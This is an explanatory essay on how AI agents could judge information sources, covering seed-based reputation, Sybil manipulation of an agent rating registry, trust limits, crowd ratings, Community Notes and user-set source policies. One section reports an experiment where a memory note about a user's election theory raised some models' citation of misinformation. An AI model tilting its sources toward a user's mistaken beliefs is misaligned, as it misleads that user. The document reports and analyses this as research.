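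Whoever picks the seeds therefore has a lot of power, and so do the seeds themselves. If one seed out of three belonged to the fake group in the example, the group's share would rise from 5.4% to about 37% (with *a* at 0.15). Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few seeds, perhaps the network's designers, and leave better methods to later research. They add that seeds can stay anonymous, which protects them from bribery and threats but also prevents a source with a low score from finding out whose judgement led to the score. Traupman calls the seeds' power "an invitation for corruption" and found that Sybils created by a seed had, on average, nine times the reputation of Sybils created by anyone else.

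Seeds can also exclude honest sources by accident. If the seeds were five large English-language publishers, a careful newsletter in Welsh might score zero because no chain of citations led to it. An agent that requires a minimum score would then ignore the newsletter, just as it would under Bondar's zero rule, although nobody had assessed it.

Seeds can differ from user to user. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) note in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that Cheng and Friedman also found some asymmetric functions that resist Sybils. In such a system, a doctor and a historian could start from different seeds and reach different scores for the same source.

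### What happened when anyone could rate an AI agent

*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) observes that many reputation systems are vulnerable and rely for protection on secret algorithms, low stakes or outside information about who is malicious. ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, is an open system that operates without much of that protection. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026. An agent that needs a service can check how other agents are rated before it pays one of them.

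ERC-8004 collects ratings of agents as service providers, not ratings of information sources, so it is only indirect evidence about how a similar system for sources would work. But it is a large, recent test of what happens when anyone can open an account and leave a rating.

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, covering about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings. The registry's only rule against cheating is that owners can't rate their own agents, but owners can get round it by opening a new account. To find such accounts, the researchers looked up who had first put money into each reviewer's account. They grouped reviewers whose money traced back to the same account and flagged them as probable Sybils.

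| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Agents owned by the top 1% of accounts | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

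A shared source of money doesn't prove a shared owner, since two strangers could have bought their first cryptocurrency from the same exchange, so the percentages may be too high. But members of the largest groups also moved from agent to agent leaving the same scores and labels, which independent customers would be unlikely to do. On BNB Smart Chain, the 59.2% amounts to only 45 accounts, which wrote nearly all the ratings.

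The flagged ratings didn't always raise agents' scores. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the ratings may have come from software that filled the registry with activity without trying to promote any particular agent.

On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the ratings had no supporting evidence, neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Reviewers also used the same field for incompatible values, including scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Because the registry accepts almost any number, the owner in the earlier example could replace the ninety fake ratings with a single rating of 812, which would cost about five cents and raise the average from 20 to 92.

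The specification includes a warning that the raw average is vulnerable to Sybils, and it leaves scoring to outside services, so the standard's designers could fairly say they never meant anyone to use that average. At least one service, Helixa, already computes its own scores. But if most agents came to rely on one such service, it would have much the same power as the operator of a central registry, even though the underlying ratings were public and open to all.

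Ownership of the registered agents was also concentrated on two of the three blockchains. Some platforms register agents in bulk and then hand them to users, which is an innocent explanation for part of this concentration. Still, a few participants can come to dominate an open registry. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, repeat a common complaint that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only", and report that mainstream AI has yet to really adopt decentralized governance.

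Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each kind of rating, a limit on each reviewer's influence, and proof that the reviewer dealt with the agent. The first two would also suit information sources. Proof of dealing would help less, because someone can pay for an article without being able to judge it. The researchers also want the cost of influencing a score to rise with the money at stake. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received about 70 cents, and manipulating a score cost 1/259 of that. A supplement seller would have far more to gain from a good rating for health information.

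### Limiting what fakes can do

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) describes a system that limits how much money fake accounts can take but doesn't try to detect them. Each agent sets a dollar limit on its trust in each agent it knows, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these limits, or several chains together, can cover it.

Suppose two honest agents each trust a dishonest one for $10. The dishonest agent can create thousands of fakes that trust one another for $1,000 each, but any payment from an honest agent to any of them must still cross one of the two $10 links. The honest agents can therefore have at most $20 at risk at once. A pending payment uses up part of the limit on each link along its route. Good feedback restores that part, and bad feedback removes it permanently.

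The rule about bad feedback allows a different attack: a dishonest buyer could pay honest sellers and then complain, to use up the trust between honest agents. AgentValve makes this costly by requiring buyers to earn their links to honest sellers through real payments, and by capping the length of each chain. In tests with Ethereum data and up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the predicted limits. Approving an ordinary payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21.

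AgentValve also starts from seeds, which it calls TrustRoots and assumes are honest. A new seller can get its first link by paying a TrustRoot a fee. The fee deters fakes, but it also gives the TrustRoots control over paid entry, so a small seller's access may depend on their terms.

Earlier systems applied the same idea to votes, which are closer to ratings of sources. If two honest members had each vouched for the owner in the first example, and each vouch allowed one vote, only two of the ninety fake ratings would count. The average would rise from 20 to 33 instead of to 92. Limits like these only restrict the number of dishonest ratings, so if the ten honest raters are wrong about a drug reference, the score will still be wrong.

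### Asking a cross-section of the public

Crowds do much better when someone else chooses who takes part. *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (Pennycook and Rand, 2019) describes two experiments in which nearly 2,000 Americans rated how much they trusted 60 news websites. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both groups trusted them much more than hyperpartisan or fake news sites. When the researchers weighted the two parties equally, the public's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

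As with professional news raters, much of that agreement probably came from easy cases, because the list included both well-known newspapers and sites that published blatant falsehoods.

The crowd also judged sites much less accurately when the researchers excluded people who didn't know a site. People tend to distrust names they have never heard. This helped the crowd rate the fake sites correctly, but it would lower the rating of the newsletter on drug side effects just as much.

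People might rate sources less honestly if they know their ratings will affect what others see. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand tested this in *Will the Crowd Game the Algorithm?* (2020) by telling half their participants that their answers would inform social media rankings. That group's ratings were more polarized, but they separated good sources from bad about as well as the other group's.

Choosing raters at random is also a strong defence against Sybils. Suppose a registry surveys 1,000 people about a source that honest people rate at 20, and an attacker controls 1% of the list from which the registry picks raters. The average will rise only to about 21, because the attacker can't volunteer more accounts. But the list must be made up of real people, so the registry still relies on a survey company or some other body to check identities.

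### Agreement across political divides

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, lets volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The core of the scoring method predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n*:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here *μ* is the average of all ratings and *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater usually is. The rater's viewpoint is *f*ᵤ and the note's slant is *f*ₙ, and the software learns both from the ratings without anyone labelling people as left or right. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the helpfulness that viewpoint can't explain. In the basic model, a note needs an *i*ₙ of at least about 0.4 to appear.

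A simplified example shows how this differs from an average. Suppose 90 raters have viewpoint +1 and 10 have viewpoint −1, *μ* is 0.5 and nobody is unusually generous. All 90 raters with viewpoint +1 rate one note helpful (1), and all 10 with viewpoint −1 rate it unhelpful (0). A second note is rated helpful by 90% of each group. Both notes have a plain average of 0.9. But for the first note, *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ is 0.5 and *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ is −0.5, so *i*ₙ is zero. The second note has an *i*ₙ of 0.4 and appears.

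Ninety fake accounts that all vote the same way would therefore achieve little. An attacker would need accounts on both sides, each with a convincing history of ratings. X also requires contributors to have a verified phone number, so phone companies act as the kind of hidden identity authority that Douceur described.

Notes are easier to block than to publish because publication requires agreement among raters, which gives any organised minority something close to a veto. In simulations reported in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong and colleagues (2025) found that hostile raters making up 5% to 20% of the total could suppress helpful notes they targeted.

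Community Notes has also been slow, and it leaves most disputes without a verdict. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a nonprofit, studied 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that more than 90% never appeared publicly. Some of those were presumably duplicates or bad notes. Notes that did appear took an average of 14 days in 2025, down from more than 100 in 2022. X began letting AI programs write notes in 2025, which speeds up the writing, but human raters still have to agree on them.

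Community notes limit sharing more when they appear early. Slaughter and colleagues, in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), estimated that reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared. Over a post's lifetime, the reduction was only just over 10%, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

Delay would matter less for rating sources, since a source's reliability rarely changes in a fortnight. When it does, as with the CDC's page on vaccines and autism, a score based on years of ratings would be slow to reflect the change. Political division would be a bigger problem, because a method that rewards agreement would probably give neither Fox News nor CNN a high score, even for stories both report accurately. This would avoid favouring one side but give an agent little help in choosing between the two.

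The newsletter on drug side effects, by contrast, would get too few ratings to have a score. If an agent counted the missing score as zero, the newsletter would stay unread, and nobody would learn enough about it to rate it.

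## User-set trust policies: letting each person choose

A user-set trust policy is a source policy chosen by the person or organisation the agent works for. Someone who already reads the newsletter on drug side effects, for example, could tell their agent to include it without waiting for strangers to rate it. Two people who disagree about a source can each have an agent that follows their view.

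People can pick or block individual sites, adopt a list that someone else maintains, or state a preference in words. Picking sites is precise, but it only covers sites the person has heard of. A list can cover thousands of sites, but whoever maintains it makes the judgements. In words, people can ask for things that no list captures, such as "prefer outlets that correct their mistakes", but the agent has to interpret the request. Participants in *PILOT* (2025), a study of tools for building social media feeds, wanted to filter by vague qualities such as credibility, which are hard to write as rules.

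### What people can already set

Google's Preferred Sources lets people pick sites to see more often in Top Stories, the news box in its search results. Google's *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search* reports that over half of early testers chose four or more sites. People had picked nearly 90,000 different sites by December 2025 (Google, 2025) and more than 600,000 by August 2026 (Loew, 2026, *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News*).

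These totals count sites, so they don't show how many people use the feature. Six months after the launch, Digiday's *Media Briefing* reported that Google hadn't told publishers how many people had selected them. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content in AI* says people are twice as likely to click through to a preferred source. But people pick sites they already like, so many of those clicks might have happened anyway.

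In May 2026 Google extended the feature to AI Overviews and AI Mode. 9to5Google's *Google AI Mode and AI Overviews will highlight your Preferred Sources* explains that a "Preferred" badge appeared only when a chosen site was already in the answer. Google was working on making its AI features show chosen sites more often, but until it does, picking the newsletter won't get Google's AI to read it.

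The search engine Kagi lets users set each site to pin, higher, normal, lower or block. It publishes a leaderboard of the sites its users block most, and versions of Pinterest fill the top seven places. Users seem to block sites largely to remove clutter, not to avoid opinions they dislike.

Brave, another search engine, lets people share whole lists, which it calls Goggles. Brave's *Introducing Rerank* mentions lists called "News from the left" and "News from the right". Anyone can copy a published list and change it. Brave's AI answers draw only partly on the re-ranked results, so a site that a user has removed might still influence an answer. Developers can also apply Goggles to searches that supply material to a language model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's domain filters are likewise settings for developers, and someone using an ordinary chatbot mostly has to ask the chatbot to use or avoid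 particular sites.

The social network Bluesky lets people choose labelling services, which mark posts as, say, rude or misleading. Each user then decides whether to hide posts with a given label, show a warning or ignore the label. Outsiders have been able to run these services since March 2024. According to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024), one of the five most active catered to Japanese players of the game Final Fantasy 14. But Bluesky builds its own labelling service into its app, and users can add others but can't remove that one. Anyone who objects to the built-in service has to use a different app.

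### The argument from autonomy

The case for letting people choose has four premises:

1. How reliable a source needs to be depends on what the person wants it for.
2. The person who relies on an answer bears most of the cost if it is wrong.
3. On contested questions, no company or government has the authority to decide what adults may read.
4. People can choose sources reasonably well, or can choose someone competent to do it for them.

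If all four are true, each person should set the source policy for their own agent.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since a historian of propaganda needs sources that a patient should avoid. The second holds for an adult choosing a painkiller for himself, but not for a parent choosing one for a child.

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford University, defends something close to the third premise. In *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), he argues that it would be illegitimate to use public or private power to suppress toxic but lawful speech. He asks people who want platforms to protect democracy how they would feel if a media tycoon like Rupert Murdoch controlled Twitter, which Elon Musk bought the following year. The premise is weaker for drug safety, but even medicines regulators mostly control what companies may sell and claim, and they don't stop patients from reading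 a newsletter.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, reply that users needn't understand how a filter works, because they can pick a provider they trust, such as a newspaper or their church. Choosing one organisation is easier than judging thousands of websites, but someone who judges newspapers poorly may be no better at choosing a provider to judge them.

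### A market for filters

In 2020 a Stanford working group led by Fukuyama proposed "middleware", independent software that sits between a large platform and its users and selects or labels what they see. In *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* (2021), Fukuyama finds antitrust law, government regulation of content, data portability and privacy law each inadequate for reducing platforms' power over political speech. He prefers a competitive market of middleware companies.

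A medical charity might publish a list of health sources for AI agents, and a local newspaper might publish a list of sources on council politics. A user would subscribe to both, and the agent would apply whichever list suited the question. The developer would have to let its product use outside lists, but would no longer decide which sources everyone's agent could read.

Keller (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, says middleware would have to process huge amounts of platform data, pay everyone involved, cover the cost of curation, and protect privacy. Source lists avoid some of the difficulty because there are far fewer sources to rate than posts on a social network. An agent could also download a list and apply it without telling the list's author what the user had asked. Someone still has to pay for the reviewing, and Fukuyama's group thought the law would need to make platforms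 share some of their advertising revenue.

The largest trial of middleware so far is Bluesky's system of custom feeds, in which outsiders write the rules that select posts. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, interviewed 24 people who make feeds and two who build feed-making tools, and analysed 88,302 feeds. Nearly all the work was unpaid. One developer, whose tool hosts thousands of feeds, said donations from about 150 supporters no longer covered the server costs. Volunteers may be able to maintain a list of gardening posts, but checking drug references takes paid experts.

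Even a thriving market would leave some decisions with the providers. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) points out that middleware companies would still define the categories and thresholds, and users would pick from presets. A user who thinks NewsGuard puts too much weight on corrections can switch to another rater but can't change the weight. Lists that people can copy and edit, like Goggles, reduce this problem for anyone willing to edit them.

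### Most people keep the default

In January 2026 the most popular custom feed in Zhou and colleagues' data had 50,757 likes, while the median among feeds with any likes was three. Bluesky (2026) reports 41.41 million users at the end of 2025, so about one user in 800 had liked the most popular one. Likes understate use, because people can read a feed without liking it, and one creator said his feed had to serve a million people at once during major events. But creators complained that new users didn't know custom feeds existed.

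Bluesky's own labelling service, by contrast, reaches every user from the start. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues checked its labels by hand in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026). They agreed with 83.7% of the labels in a sample of labelled posts, but in a random sample of posts they found about four and a half times as much harmful material as the service had labelled. These figures depend on the researchers' own judgements, and others might judge the posts differently. Still, users who never subscribe to another service get the default's protection and are also subject to its mistakes.

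*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with American Google users. When some of them had to choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. The researchers changed other users' default from Google to Bing, and many of those users never switched back. The first result suggests that most people who used Google preferred it, or thought they did. The second is harder to explain as a preference, and the researchers attribute it to inattention.

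Defenders of user choice can argue that keeping a default is also an exercise of autonomy, but this holds only for people who know about the alternatives and don't care. Most people whose agents left out the newsletter would probably never have noticed the setting. User choice therefore helps the people who use it, while whoever sets the default still decides for everyone else.

A screen asking people to choose a list would probably have little effect, judging by the 1.1-point change. Letting people try a different list might do more. Allcott and colleagues also paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and a third of those who accepted wanted to keep it. An agent could occasionally answer a question twice, once with the default sources and once with another list, and let the user compare the answers.

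### Choosing only agreeable sources

Some of Fukuyama's critics argued that middleware could make toxic content worse, because people who want conspiracy theories would choose filters that supplied them. Evidence from search partly supports this worry. Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search*, compared the results Google showed people during two American election seasons with what they went on to read, and found that the participants' own choices were more partisan. Agents that followed such choices might narrow what people read more than search engines do.

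Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested how strongly an agent responds to what it knows about a user. He gave six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, every model saw the same ten search results: three each from left-leaning, centrist, and right-leaning publishers, and one article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory. In some trials, the agent's memory contained a short note about the user.

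Adding the note "The user likes to read [publisher]" made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. Khan and colleagues had found that telling older models not to favour any outlet had little effect, so naming a favourite seems much more effective than asking for neutrality.

Hagar measured political balance as

$$\text{balance}=\frac{R-L}{n},$$

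where *R* and *L* are the numbers of right- and left-leaning articles among the first *n* cited, up to three. A note that the user was a Republican raised the average by 0.125. Swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one changes the balance of three articles by 2/3, so the shift was equivalent to one such swap in about every five answers. A note that the user was a Democrat had a smaller effect, which wasn't statistically significant.

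The most worrying note said that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. It raised the citation rate for the misinformation articles by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 cited them in 54% of answers, up from 24% without the note, while the three OpenAI models never cited them. Because the note mixed distrust with a specific theory, an agent may have cited an article for its relevance to the theory, perhaps to rebut it. Hagar also points out that a citation isn't an endorsement.

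The experiment tested agents, not people's choices. None of the notes told the agent which sources to use, so the results are a warning that someone who mentions a favourite newspaper in passing may change the sources behind later answers without meaning to set a policy. *PILOT* recommends that people be able to see, edit and delete what an agent has stored about their preferences. An agent could also ask the person whether to favour that newspaper from now on.

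Personalisation can narrow choices even when nobody is avoiding disagreement. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) had AI agents choose Facebook pages on behalf of 1,000 users. Agents given information about the user made more distinctive choices than generic agents, but apparently less varied ones.

The alternative isn't neutral either. Without any note, all six of Hagar's models leaned left in their first three citations, although the search results were balanced. A conservative who asks for more conservative sources may be correcting for this. An agent could reasonably follow that preference when ranking sources and still mention strong evidence against its answer, unless the user had asked it not to.

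### Popular lists as new gatekeepers

Millions of people who use ad blockers have adopted the same list of advertisements to block, EasyList. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe how it became the standard although only a few volunteers maintained it. Anyone could read it, dispute an entry or start a rival version, but wrongly blocked items could still stay on it for weeks or months.

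In 2011 the company behind Adblock Plus, a popular ad blocker, began letting through ads that met its standards for unintrusiveness. It turned this setting on by default and charged larger advertisers for inclusion, so it was earning money by showing ads to people who had installed its product to block them. The owner of a popular source list could similarly charge publishers for a place on it and rely on users not to check.

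Users who objected could move to uBlock Origin, a rival without a paid programme. Google then changed what Chrome extensions could do, which limited blockers, including uBlock Origin. Google cited security and performance, and developers disagree about how much blocking power was lost. Firefox kept the older system, so people can still get full blocking by switching to it. A right to choose a list therefore gives users little control if the company that makes the agent can restrict what lists do.

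Gamba and colleagues see the same risk in the Model Context Protocol, which agents use to reach tools. AI platform companies sit on the board of the foundation that governs it, but user organisations have no formal place. The protocol is still young enough to change. A rule requiring agents to accept source lists in a common format would let users take a list from one company's agent to another's.

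Small list makers can also disappear. *Last Month in Bluesky* (2024) reports that the two biggest community-run moderation labelling services closed in the same month. One of them, Aegis, had faced criticism over wrong labels and its moderators' behaviour, and decided it had lost the community's trust. Its subscribers could fall back on Bluesky's built-in service. If a user's chosen list disappears, the agent should tell the user instead of quietly reverting to the developer's default.

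### When an agent acts on a bad choice

Suppose a parent limits an agent to websites that say vaccines cause autism, and also lets it manage the family's calendar. The agent reads that a vaccine is dangerous and cancels the child's vaccination appointment. The autonomy argument is a good reason to let the parent read those websites, but a much weaker reason to allow the cancellation, because the child bears the risk and didn't choose the sources.

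Developers could let an agent read anything its user chose, but require it to check a narrower set of sources or get explicit confirmation before an action that might injure someone else. If an article led the agent to consider canceling a child's vaccination, it would first show the parent the standard medical advice and ask whether to cancel. A parent with the legal right to cancel could still do so, but the agent couldn't cancel because of one bad article without the parent deciding to.

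If agents may act only on information from a stricter list of sources, someone still has to decide what goes on that list. But the list would only need to cover a few kinds of action, such as changing a prescription or moving someone else's money, and it wouldn't restrict what anyone could learn.

### Four policies and one medical question

Suppose the person who takes warfarin works for a delivery company and uses its staff assistant to ask whether he can take paracetamol every day for back pain. Four policies apply:

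- A law requires any agent that answers questions about medicines to consult the national regulator and pass on its warnings.
- The developer's default allows regulators, medical journals and insurers' drug guides, but blocks small newsletters.
- The employer's list contains only its health insurer's drug guide.
- The user wants medical journals and the newsletter on drug side effects, and has blocked government agencies because he distrusts them.

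Under a top-down order, the law comes first, then the developer, the employer and the user. Each can narrow what the level above allows but can't widen it. This resembles how OpenAI and Anthropic rank instructions today. Under a user-first order, the law still comes first, but the user comes second. The employer, and then the developer, decide only about sources the user hasn't mentioned.

| Source | Top-down order | User-first order |
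|---|---|---|
| Medicines regulator | Read, because the law requires it | Read, because the law requires it |
| Insurer's drug guide | Read | Read, because the user has no view on it |
| Medical journals | Not read, because the employer left them out | Read |
| Newsletter on drug side effects | Not read, because the developer blocks it | Read |

Suppose the insurer's guide says only that paracetamol is the preferred painkiller for people on warfarin. The regulator adds that occasional doses are fine but prolonged daily use can increase the risk of bleeding, as Britain's approved product information says. The agent gives this warning under both orders. With the user first, it can also add trial results from the journals on particular daily doses, and side effects that the newsletter's readers have reported.

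Without the law, the top-down order would leave only the insurer's guide, and the user would never see the warning. Under the user-first order, the agent would probably still find the warning in the journals. But a user who had blocked the journals too, and trusted only a newsletter that called paracetamol harmless, could miss it. A minimum legal requirement therefore protects people from their employers' choices as well as their own, by adding a source instead of removing any.

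The agent should tell the user which rules changed its answer. Under the top-down order, it should say that the law required it to consult the regulator despite his setting, and that company and developer settings stopped it from reading the journals and the newsletter. He can then ask a pharmacist or use his own agent at home. Under the user-first order, it should say the same about the regulator and make clear which statements come only from the newsletter. Either way, the warning should come first, followed by a sentence or two of explanation.

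Software that merges lists needs to record who wrote each rule. When Goggles conflict, Brave generally gives priority to rules that remove a site, then rules that raise it, then rules that lower it. That order is sensible for one person's search results, but in this example it would let the user's block remove the regulator, a source the law requires.

### The employer's agent and the employee's health

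The delivery company and its employee want different things from the staff assistant. The company may prefer the insurer's guide because it is cheap, or because it steers people towards treatments the plan covers. The employee wants to avoid a bleed. The company's choice doesn't count as a user's choice under the autonomy argument, because the company doesn't bear the medical risk.

A hospital has a better claim to decide which sources its agent trusts. If a nurse asks the agent about a patient's dose, the hospital is responsible for the treatment and the patient bears the risk, so a newsletter the nurse likes shouldn't override the hospital's drug references. If she asks about her own back pain during a break, her preferences should count for more. The same agent might need to put the hospital's policy first for the first question and the nurse's first for the second. When it can't tell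 which applies, it could ask whether the question concerns a patient.

An employer could also refuse to let its agent answer personal health questions. That would be more honest than having it answer from one insurer's guide without saying so, and an employee with his own agent would lose little.

Personal source preferences also need protection from employers. Someone who asks an agent to favour a cancer charity, a trade union's website or a religious newspaper reveals something about himself. Bluesky doesn't publish which labelling services a person subscribes to, but the companies that run its servers can work it out. A workplace agent could keep an employee's list on his own device and apply it there. The company could then set limits on his work without learning whom he trusts.
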